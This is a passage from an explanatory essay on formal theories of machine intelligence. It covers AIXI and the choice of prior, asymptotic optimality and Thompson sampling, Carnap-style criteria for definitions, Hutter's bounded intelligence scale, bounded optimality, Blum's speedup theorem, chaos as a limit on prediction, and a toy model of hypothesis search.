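A more practical approach is to choose problems that have the same simplest answer on nearly all machines. In José Hernández-Orallo's C-Test, people or programs continue sequences such as a, d, g, j, where one continuation (m) has a much simpler explanation than the rest. Legg and Hutter point out that this makes the test less sensitive to the choice of machine, but they object that it only tests prediction, whereas an intelligent agent also has to act. The dogmatic prior causes harm only when the agent acts, so the C-Test avoids that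 problem by not testing action.

Leike and Hutter show that some priors are disastrous, but not that an AIXI built on an ordinary programming language would behave foolishly. It might well be superb. But saying that an agent is superb on any sensible machine is a weaker claim than saying it is the most intelligent agent possible, and the ranking of two excellent agents may still depend on which sensible machine is used.

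### Optimal in the long run

Leike's thesis, which extends this work, compares eight definitions of an optimal agent. One requires the maximum reward on every turn, which is impossible in environments that don't offer that much. Another requires acting optimally from the start, which an agent can only do if it knows the environment in advance. Several others depend on the prior. Leike concludes that only *asymptotic optimality* is both objective and demanding enough to exclude some agents. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every environment, the gap between its expected future reward and the best it could still get shrinks to zero over time.

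Laurent Orseau showed that AIXI fails this test. At some point it stops experimenting because its current strategy has a higher expected reward. If the environment later changes so that an experiment would lead to more reward, AIXI never detects the change. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) also notes that a bad universal prior can keep AIXI from ever acting optimally, and that more exploration can fix this.

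One solution is *Thompson sampling*, a method from the 1930s. The agent picks an environment at random, according to its current weights, and acts for a while as if it were the real one. Then it updates its weights and picks again. In the coin game with the dogmatic prior, such an agent would eventually pick an environment that doesn't punish disobedience. It would guess heads once, see that it wasn't punished, and drop the dogma. Leike proves that Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal on average for any prior that gives the true environment some weight. If the agent can also always recover from its mistakes, and the way it discounts later rewards meets some mild conditions, its average loss per turn shrinks to zero.

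The standard has serious weaknesses as a definition of the best agent. It compares what an agent gets with the best it could still get, so an agent can become asymptotically optimal by ruining its prospects. In the two-button case, an agent that presses the wrong button can never earn a reward afterwards, so whatever it does from then on is optimal.

Asymptotically optimal agents also have to explore a great deal, even when they can tell that exploring is likely to lose reward or be dangerous. Leike gives an example with 101 levers, in which the first always gives a reward of 0.99, one of the other 100 gives 1, and the rest give nothing. An agent that pulls the first lever 100 times loses only 1 point compared with the best possible result. Thompson sampling tries the others until it finds the one that gives 1, which takes about 50 pulls on average, so it loses about 50 points. It does better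 in the end, but it gains only 0.01 per pull on the first agent, so it needs about 5,000 more pulls to catch up.

Asymptotic optimality doesn't identify a single best agent either, because the first million turns don't affect whether an agent meets the standard. Two agents can both meet it even if one learns a thousand times faster, and most people would call the faster one more intelligent. To count the early turns, we have to assign weights to turns and environments. Leike therefore regards AIXI as a "relative" theory of intelligence that depends on the choice of prior.

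### Bennett's upper bound

The computer scientist Michael Timothy Bennett thinks the problem comes from treating an agent as software. What a program does depends on the hardware that runs it, so the program's length is not an objective fact. He calls the mistake *computational dualism*, by analogy with the view that the mind is separate from the body. In his alternative, the agent is part of its environment, and its body determines which differences it can detect and what it can do.

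Bennett also replaces simplicity with *weakness*. Of two rules that fit what an agent has learned, the weaker one is compatible with more possible outcomes, regardless of which is shorter to write down. He proves that choosing the weakest rule gives the best chance of handling new cases correctly, and uses this to derive an upper bound on intelligent behaviour that doesn't refer to a universal machine. He concludes that real systems will be more limited than theories like AIXI suggest.

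This has the advantage of removing the dependence on a programming language. But the proof treats all tasks that can be expressed in the agent's terms as equally likely, which is also a prior. It may be more natural than one based on program length, but someone who expects certain tasks to be more common than others has no reason to accept it, and a stronger rule may be the better choice for them. The bound is objective once we accept the even weighting, much as AIXI's score is once we accept a particular machine.

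### Judging the definitions themselves

Perhaps it is a mistake to ask which definition of intelligence is the true one. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, follows the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who held that a precise replacement for a vague everyday concept can't be right or wrong, only more or less satisfactory. Carnap judged such replacements by four criteria:

- *Similarity*: the new concept should apply in most of the cases where people used the old one. Defining intelligence as the time someone takes to run 100 metres fails here.
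- *Exactness*: the rules for using it should be clear. A dictionary definition in terms of "understanding" fails, because "understanding" is no clearer than "intelligence".
- *Fruitfulness*: it should help scientists to formulate general laws.
- *Simplicity*: it should be as simple as the other criteria allow.

A new concept may give up some similarity to gain fruitfulness. Zoologists did this when they stopped counting whales as fish.

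Chen applies the criteria to six definitions of intelligence: IQ test scores, solving complex problems, maximising reward, adapting to an environment, learning efficiently, and predicting. He finds prediction the most promising but thinks it doesn't explain how predictions lead to useful behaviour. He therefore defines intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from those predictions.

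AIXI with a dogmatic prior shows why the second ability matters. Leike and Hutter point out that AIXI always learns to predict the rewards of the policy it follows. The player who guesses "no heads" forever correctly predicts that it will win a quarter of the time. But it is wrong about the results of guesses it never makes, so its accurate predictions help it little.

By Carnap's criteria, the Legg and Hutter measure does well on exactness, but only after someone has chosen a machine. Its similarity to the everyday concept also depends on that choice, since on some machines the measure ranks an agent that does nothing near the top. Chen's definition is closer to ordinary usage, but it doesn't specify how to weight environments either. An agent may benefit greatly from its predictions in one environment and hardly at all in another, so we have to decide how much each environment counts before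 we can say which of two agents benefits more overall.

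## Limited computation and whether quality has a ceiling

If everyone agreed on how to weight the environments, the Legg and Hutter measure would give every agent a score between 0 and 1, with AIXI scoring highest. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter asks whether intelligence could still rise far above the human level on a scale with a maximum.

### Three worlds with a ceiling

Hutter argues from simple worlds to the real one:

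1. Tic-tac-toe has optimal strategies, and a program can learn one by playing against itself.
2. Chess also has an optimal strategy, which is to search every line of play to the end of the game. No computer can do this in practice, so players can approach perfect play but not reach it.
3. In the real world, an agent may face any computable environment. AIXI has the highest score, but no computer can run it, so real agents can only get closer to that score.

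If this is right, intelligence has an upper bound that agents can approach. The third step is the most doubtful, because it assumes that the score measures what we care about in the real world. Nothing determines the weights of environments the way a game's rules determine what counts as winning.

The claim that agents can get closer and closer to the maximum score is easier to defend. If later rewards count for less on a fixed schedule, nearly all of the total comes from a limited number of turns. A large enough table could list AIXI's actions for every history of that length, so however small a margin we choose, some program scores within that margin of the maximum. Nobody knows how to find these programs, and most of the tables would be too large to store.

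### A bounded score and an unbounded one

Hutter tests the argument by changing the scale. Suppose perfect chess has a score of 1, and a program's score I rises steadily towards it. On this scale, nothing explodes. But if we measure the same program by 1/(1 − I), its score rises without limit:

| I | 1/(1 − I) |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 |

Both scales rank all players in the same order. Hutter finds the original scale more plausible because an increase of 0.001 anywhere on it seems to make a program only slightly more intelligent. This argument relies on intuition, and a different use of the scores can make the other scale more plausible.

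Suppose I is the chance that an agent gets any one step of a project right, and a single mistake ruins the project. With 1,000 steps, an agent with a score of 0.99 succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts. One with 0.999 succeeds 37% of the time, and one with 0.9999 succeeds 90% of the time. The unbounded scale, 1/(1 − I), also has a natural meaning, which is the average number of steps until the first mistake. An employer who pays for each correct step will care about I, while one who pays only for finished projects will care more about 1/(1 − I).

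Hutter similarly suggests that in a society of agents that are all close to AIXI, a tiny lead might decide which of them survive or gain power, much as a split second decides a race. He calls the analogy with sport weak, but the formula for the score gives another reason to take tiny leads seriously. An environment whose shortest program is 1,000 bits long has a weight of 2^−1000, or less than 10^−301. An agent that fails completely there and one that succeeds perfectly may therefore have scores that agree to 300 decimal places, even though the difference would matter greatly if they lived in that environment.

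If a measure has a maximum score, no agent can exceed it. But agents scoring just below the maximum may still differ greatly in what they can do, and progress may not feel slow to anyone who lives through it.

It also doesn't show how far below the ceiling people are. Hutter doubts that humans are already near it, but he can't rule it out, since behaviour that once looked irrational has often turned out to make sense given the right goal. Humans are more intelligent than dogs, and dogs than worms, in ways that go beyond speed, and he sees no good reason why the series should stop with us.

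### The best program for a given machine

A chess program that searches every line to the end would choose the right move, but it might take 10^50 times too long, so it would lose on time in a tournament. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), object to using perfect choice as the standard for intelligent systems because no real program can meet it.

One possible repair is to ask for the best combination of thinking and acting. A chess player would then examine exactly the lines that lead to the best move available within the time limit. But working out which lines to examine also takes time, and it is often harder than the original problem. Russell and Subramanian avoid this by judging whole programs instead of individual decisions. A program has *bounded optimality* if no other program that the same machine can run does better on average in a given class of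 environments:

best program = the l in L(M) with the highest V(l, M, E)

Here M is the machine, L(M) is the set of programs it can run, and V is the average value that program l achieves on M over the environments in E, weighted by their probabilities. V automatically accounts for computation time because the environment continues while the program runs.

A finite machine always has a best program. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory holds 2^26, or about 67 million, bits, so it can hold at most 2^67,108,864 different programs. That number has about 20 million digits, but it is finite, so at least one program has the highest average. Nobody knows which program that is for tournament chess. Finding it would itself take an enormous search, done by the designer rather than by the program during a game.

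Russell and Subramanian illustrate the theory with three rules for making a decision. A better rule takes longer:

| Rule | Quality of the decision | Time on the original machine | Time on a machine twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 0.2 | 2 seconds | 1 second |
| Medium | 0.5 | 5 seconds | 2.5 seconds |
| Slow | 0.7 | 7 seconds | 3.5 seconds |

They prove that when the deadline is known, the best program runs the highest-quality rule that finishes in time. If the deadline is four seconds, the best program runs the quick rule on the original machine and the slow rule on the faster one. So the best program for the same problem depends on the machine.

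If the deadline is unknown, a program may do better to run several rules in turn and use the best answer it has when time runs out. Suppose the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next ten seconds. If the program runs the quick rule and then the medium one on the original machine, it has the quick answer from second 2 to second 7 and the medium answer after that, for an average of 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25. The slow rule alone averages 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. On the machine that is twice as fast, the slow rule alone does better, averaging 0.455 against 0.375 for the sequence.

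Russell and Subramanian also simulated a machine that reads the postcodes on letters and has to decide where each letter goes before the next one arrives. When letters came at the most productive rate, roughly six a minute, the best sequence of recognition programs did about 7% better than the best single program. The sequence used no extra computing power, so a better choice of program can raise quality on the same hardware.

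Bounded optimality avoids the problem that nobody can run AIXI, but which program is best still depends on how the environments are weighted, because V is an average over them. For example, a different mix of letters or deadlines may make a different program best.

### Making allowance for a faster machine

It would be inconvenient if every new computer required a new theory of the best program. Russell and Subramanian therefore propose a looser standard, *asymptotic bounded optimality*. A program l meets it if there is some number k such that l, on a machine k times as fast, does at least as well as any other program l′ does on the original machine, in every environment above a certain complexity:

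V*(l, kM, n) ≥ V*(l′, M, n)

V* is a program's worst result among environments of complexity n. Computer scientists make a similar allowance when they compare algorithms by how running time grows with the size of the problem, ignoring constant factors.

With this allowance, one program can handle any deadline. It runs the best program for a deadline of one second, then the best for two seconds, then four, eight and so on, and keeps the best answer so far. In the example with three rules, this program does nothing at first, then runs the quick rule twice and then the slow one. On a machine four times as fast, it has the slow rule's answer after 2.75 seconds. The best program on the original machine doesn't get an answer that good before the ten seconds are up.

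The factor of four comes from the doubling. The last run may be almost twice as long as the actual deadline requires, and all the earlier runs together take about as long as the last one.

On the original machine, however, this program averages only 0.16, compared with 0.25 for the best sequence. Both count as good designs under the looser standard, which depends less on the machine because it ignores differences that a user might notice. Russell and Subramanian would accept a program under this standard "unless k were enormous", but people could disagree about how large k may be.

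They hope that good designs will stay good over a fairly wide range of machines, as long as the machine isn't so small that every change in size matters or so powerful that it can compute perfect choices anyway. This seems reasonable for many engineering problems, but they present it as speculation.

### Problems with no fastest program

A machine with limited memory has a best program because it can hold only finitely many. If memory is unlimited but programs are still judged partly by how many steps they take, there may be no best program. The computer scientist Manuel Blum proved in 1967 that some problems have no fastest program, because for every program that solves them there is a much faster one.

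*Fundamentals of Computing* (2020) gives a version of the theorem in which the improvement is exponential. If one program takes t steps, another takes roughly the logarithm of t. For example, if the first needs 2^1,000 steps, the second needs about a thousand, and a third is faster than the second by the same rule. The theorem also holds for even larger improvements, so these problems don't have a nearly fastest program either.

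The improvements can continue forever, even though no program can take fewer than zero steps, because each one may fail on a finite number of inputs. The second program might be faster only for inputs of more than a hundred digits, and the third only for inputs of more than a million digits. For any single input, the improvements come to an end, and a program could simply store the answer, but no program is the fastest over all inputs together.

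Other problems do have a definite limit on speed. One example, roughly, is to find the smallest number that no short program can produce within a certain time. A short program that found the number within that time would contradict its description. So whether a fastest program exists depends on the problem, and Blum constructed his problems specifically for his proof.

Blum's theorem is about speed, since all the programs in it give the same answers. It affects quality only when taking longer makes the result worse. If an agent loses something with every step it takes, and its program can be any length, then for any agent built for one of Blum's problems there may always be a better one, just as EverBetter Wine is always better the next day.

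Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, found a way around the theorem. His algorithm spends a tenth of its time looking through all possible proofs for one showing that some program solves the problem within a certain time. It spends another tenth calculating those time limits for the input at hand, and the remaining 80% running whichever program currently has the lowest limit. For any program p with a proof of this kind, the algorithm takes at most

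5 × (p's proven time limit) + d × (time needed to calculate that limit) + c

steps, where d and c don't depend on the input. Suppose somebody could multiply large tables of numbers much faster than by any known method, and could prove it. Hutter's algorithm would already be within a factor of about five of that speed on large enough tables, although nobody has discovered the method yet.

The algorithm doesn't contradict Blum, because it ignores every program that lacks a proof. But it is useless in practice, because the constant c roughly doubles with each extra binary digit in the proof. Even a proof of 1,000 binary digits makes c larger than 10^302. Hutter admits that the constants are tremendous, and presents the result partly as a warning against ignoring constants.

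He mentions a similar result for agents. For any limits on running time and program length, one can build an agent that outperforms every agent within those limits. But if the limits are t steps and l binary digits, the new agent needs about t × 2^l steps. For programs of 100 digits, that is about 10^30 times the time limit, so the new agent is not itself the best agent within the limits.

### Limits of prediction

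Some ceilings come from the world and would remain even with unlimited computation. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, consider a mind with as much computing power as we like that still has to obey the laws of physics. They point out that such a mind may have little room to outdo people at a task, either because the task is so easy that people already do it almost perfectly, like tic-tac-toe, or because it is so hard that nobody can do it well.

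*Chaotic systems*, in which small errors grow exponentially, are examples of the second kind. The weather is the standard case. According to Heninger and Johnson, after about ten days, simulations of the atmosphere are less accurate than a guess from past records for the same place.

In a chaotic system, large improvements in measurement extend a forecast only modestly. Suppose errors grow tenfold every three days, and a forecast made with current instruments stays useful until its error has grown 1,000-fold. That forecast lasts nine days. Measuring ten times as precisely adds three days, and measuring a million times as precisely adds only eighteen. Quantum physics limits how precisely anyone can measure the starting state, so these gains eventually stop. Even uncertainty on the scale of atoms can grow until it affects things large enough to see.

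The ten-day figure describes the simulations of 2023, not the ceiling. Chaos does establish that a ceiling exists and that extra intelligence brings diminishing returns on the way to it.

A chaotic system can still be predictable in some respects. We can predict that July in Paris will be warmer than January, even though we can't predict whether it will rain there on a particular day next year. Heninger and Johnson expect that a better mind might find patterns that people have missed. They add that in more complicated systems even the averages may change unpredictably, and that no mind could recover most of the information that chaos destroys.

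How much chaos limits the quality of an agent's choices depends on its options. Chaos limits how well the agent can assess options whose results depend on the details, but it may have others whose results don't. Heninger and Johnson argue that intelligence becomes much less useful where it can't improve predictions. That is right for someone who has to bet on the weather a month ahead, but someone planning a wedding a month ahead can hire a hall with a roof, and a sailor can change course when a storm appears.

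### An oracle and a random searcher

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, puts a ceiling on intelligence in a simple model of research. An agent has a pool of hypotheses, of which a share r are useful, and it tests one at a time. Its intelligence, b, runs from 0 to 1. With probability b the agent picks the most useful hypothesis in the pool, and otherwise it picks at random. The chance that its next pick is useful is therefore

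b + (1 − b) × r

An agent with b = 0 searches blindly, and one with b = 1 is an *oracle* that never picks a useless hypothesis. If 5% of the hypotheses are useful, the results are as follows:

| Intelligence b | Chance that a pick is useful | Average tests per useful hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 0.145 | 6.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.525 | 1.9 |
| 0.9 | 0.905 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The oracle's advantage over blind search is 1/r, or 20 here, and no agent can exceed it because the oracle is always right. Most of the possible gain comes well before b reaches 1. In Luuk's simulations, raising b from 0.9 to 1 made the search only 1.02 to 1.12 times as fast.

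The figure of 20 applies to a single pick from a pool that stays the same. The gap can be larger when an agent has to find all the useful hypotheses. In one simulation, about 900 useless hypotheses made up most of the pool, and the agents confirmed only around ten. An almost random searcher took 814 tests on average to get as far as it could, about 77 times as many as the 10.5 taken by an agent with b = 0.9. As the almost random searcher found useful hypotheses, the remaining ones became rarer, and it had to test most of the pool to find the last one.

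The ceiling also depends on what share of the pool is useful. Adding useless hypotheses until only 0.5% are useful raises the oracle's advantage on a single pick to a factor of 200. If a good theory instead excludes most of the useless ones, so that half of those left are useful, the advantage falls to a factor of 2. The theory speeds up everyone's search but reduces how much an intelligent agent can improve on random picking.

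Luuk argues that the model already allows for an intelligent agent to expand its pool of hypotheses, whether by thinking of ones that nobody had listed or by improving itself and then thinking of more. Some hypotheses become testable only after the agent has confirmed others, just as an inventor may need one discovery to attempt the next. An intelligent agent reaches these hypotheses sooner, but it still has to run a test at every step.

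Luuk's reply answers only part of the objection. The hypotheses that become available later were in the model from the start, along with their values, so the agent never adds a new one. The reply works for a researcher who moves through a known set of problems, but less well for one who finds a new way of describing them.

New methods of testing raise a similar difficulty. Suppose an agent invents an instrument that tests a hundred hypotheses at once. If 5% of hypotheses are useful, the agent finds about five useful ones per round even when it chooses at random, while the oracle with the old instrument finds one. Luuk points out that developing and checking the instrument also takes time. But that work happens only once, and the instrument keeps helping in later rounds. He acknowledges that the model doesn't capture such improvements because it keeps the time per test fixed.

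In these simulations, agents of every level of intelligence ended with approximately the same result, but the more intelligent ones reached it sooner. The model's ceiling is therefore mainly a limit on how efficiently an agent can search. We can learn little from it about how good a result an agent could achieve if less intelligent agents were unable to reach some results.

### Scales with no top

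A scale of intelligence doesn't have to end at 1. In 2011, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed measuring intelligence by hierarchies of environments, in which agents can be ranked by the hardest level they master. If there is always a harder level, the scale has no maximum.

When the task is to predict a sequence of zeros and ones, there can always be a harder sequence. For any program that predicts the next digit, a second program can run it and output the opposite of each prediction, so that the first program is wrong every time. For instance, a predictor that always predicts the last digit will repeat fails on 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. A better predictor can learn that pattern, but the same method produces a sequence that defeats it too. Producing each new sequence takes somewhat more computation than running the predictor it defeats, and a predictor with enough computation can learn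 to predict it.

No program is best at predicting every sequence that a computer can produce, because for any program there is another that succeeds on a sequence where the first always fails. The second program may be worse on other sequences, so this alone doesn't rank the programs. Ranking them also requires deciding which sequences belong to which level.

The open-ended view is compatible with a numerical bound. Suppose mastering level 1 earns half a point, level 2 a quarter, level 3 an eighth, and so on. Then no agent can score more than 1, even if there is no last level. If every agent has a successor that masters one more level, the scores have a limit but no maximum, like the options worth 1 − 1/n.

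*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) compares agents in pairs by how they do across environments, without giving each agent a numerical score. But someone still has to decide how to combine the results when one agent does better in some environments and worse in others.

### More than one direction

If intelligence consists of several abilities, we can't identify a maximum until we say what we are maximising. Suppose one program scores 9 for chess and 3 for weather forecasting, and another scores 6 and 7. With equal weights, the second leads 13 to 12. If chess counts double, the first leads 21 to 19.

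A single agent could be the best at both chess and forecasting if it had enough memory and time to run the best program for each side by side. On a small computer, the two programs may have to share limited memory, so improving one may make the other worse. Several programs can then exist that no other program beats at both abilities, and choosing among them requires deciding how much weight to give each ability. Each ability may also have its own kind of ceiling, as tic-tac-toe, chess and weather forecasting do.

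*Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accepts that intelligence is not a single quantity and may run into bottlenecks, but argues that neither point implies that the limits are near the human range. Animal intelligence isn't a single quantity either, yet humans far outperform chimpanzees. Brains also have limitations that computers don't share.

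The comparison with chimpanzees shows that one kind of mind can be far ahead of another even if we can't put both on one scale. An agent that is ahead in every ability we count ranks higher however we weight those abilities. The weights decide the order only when each agent is better at something. The comparison doesn't show how much better than people a mind could be, which may differ from one ability to the next.
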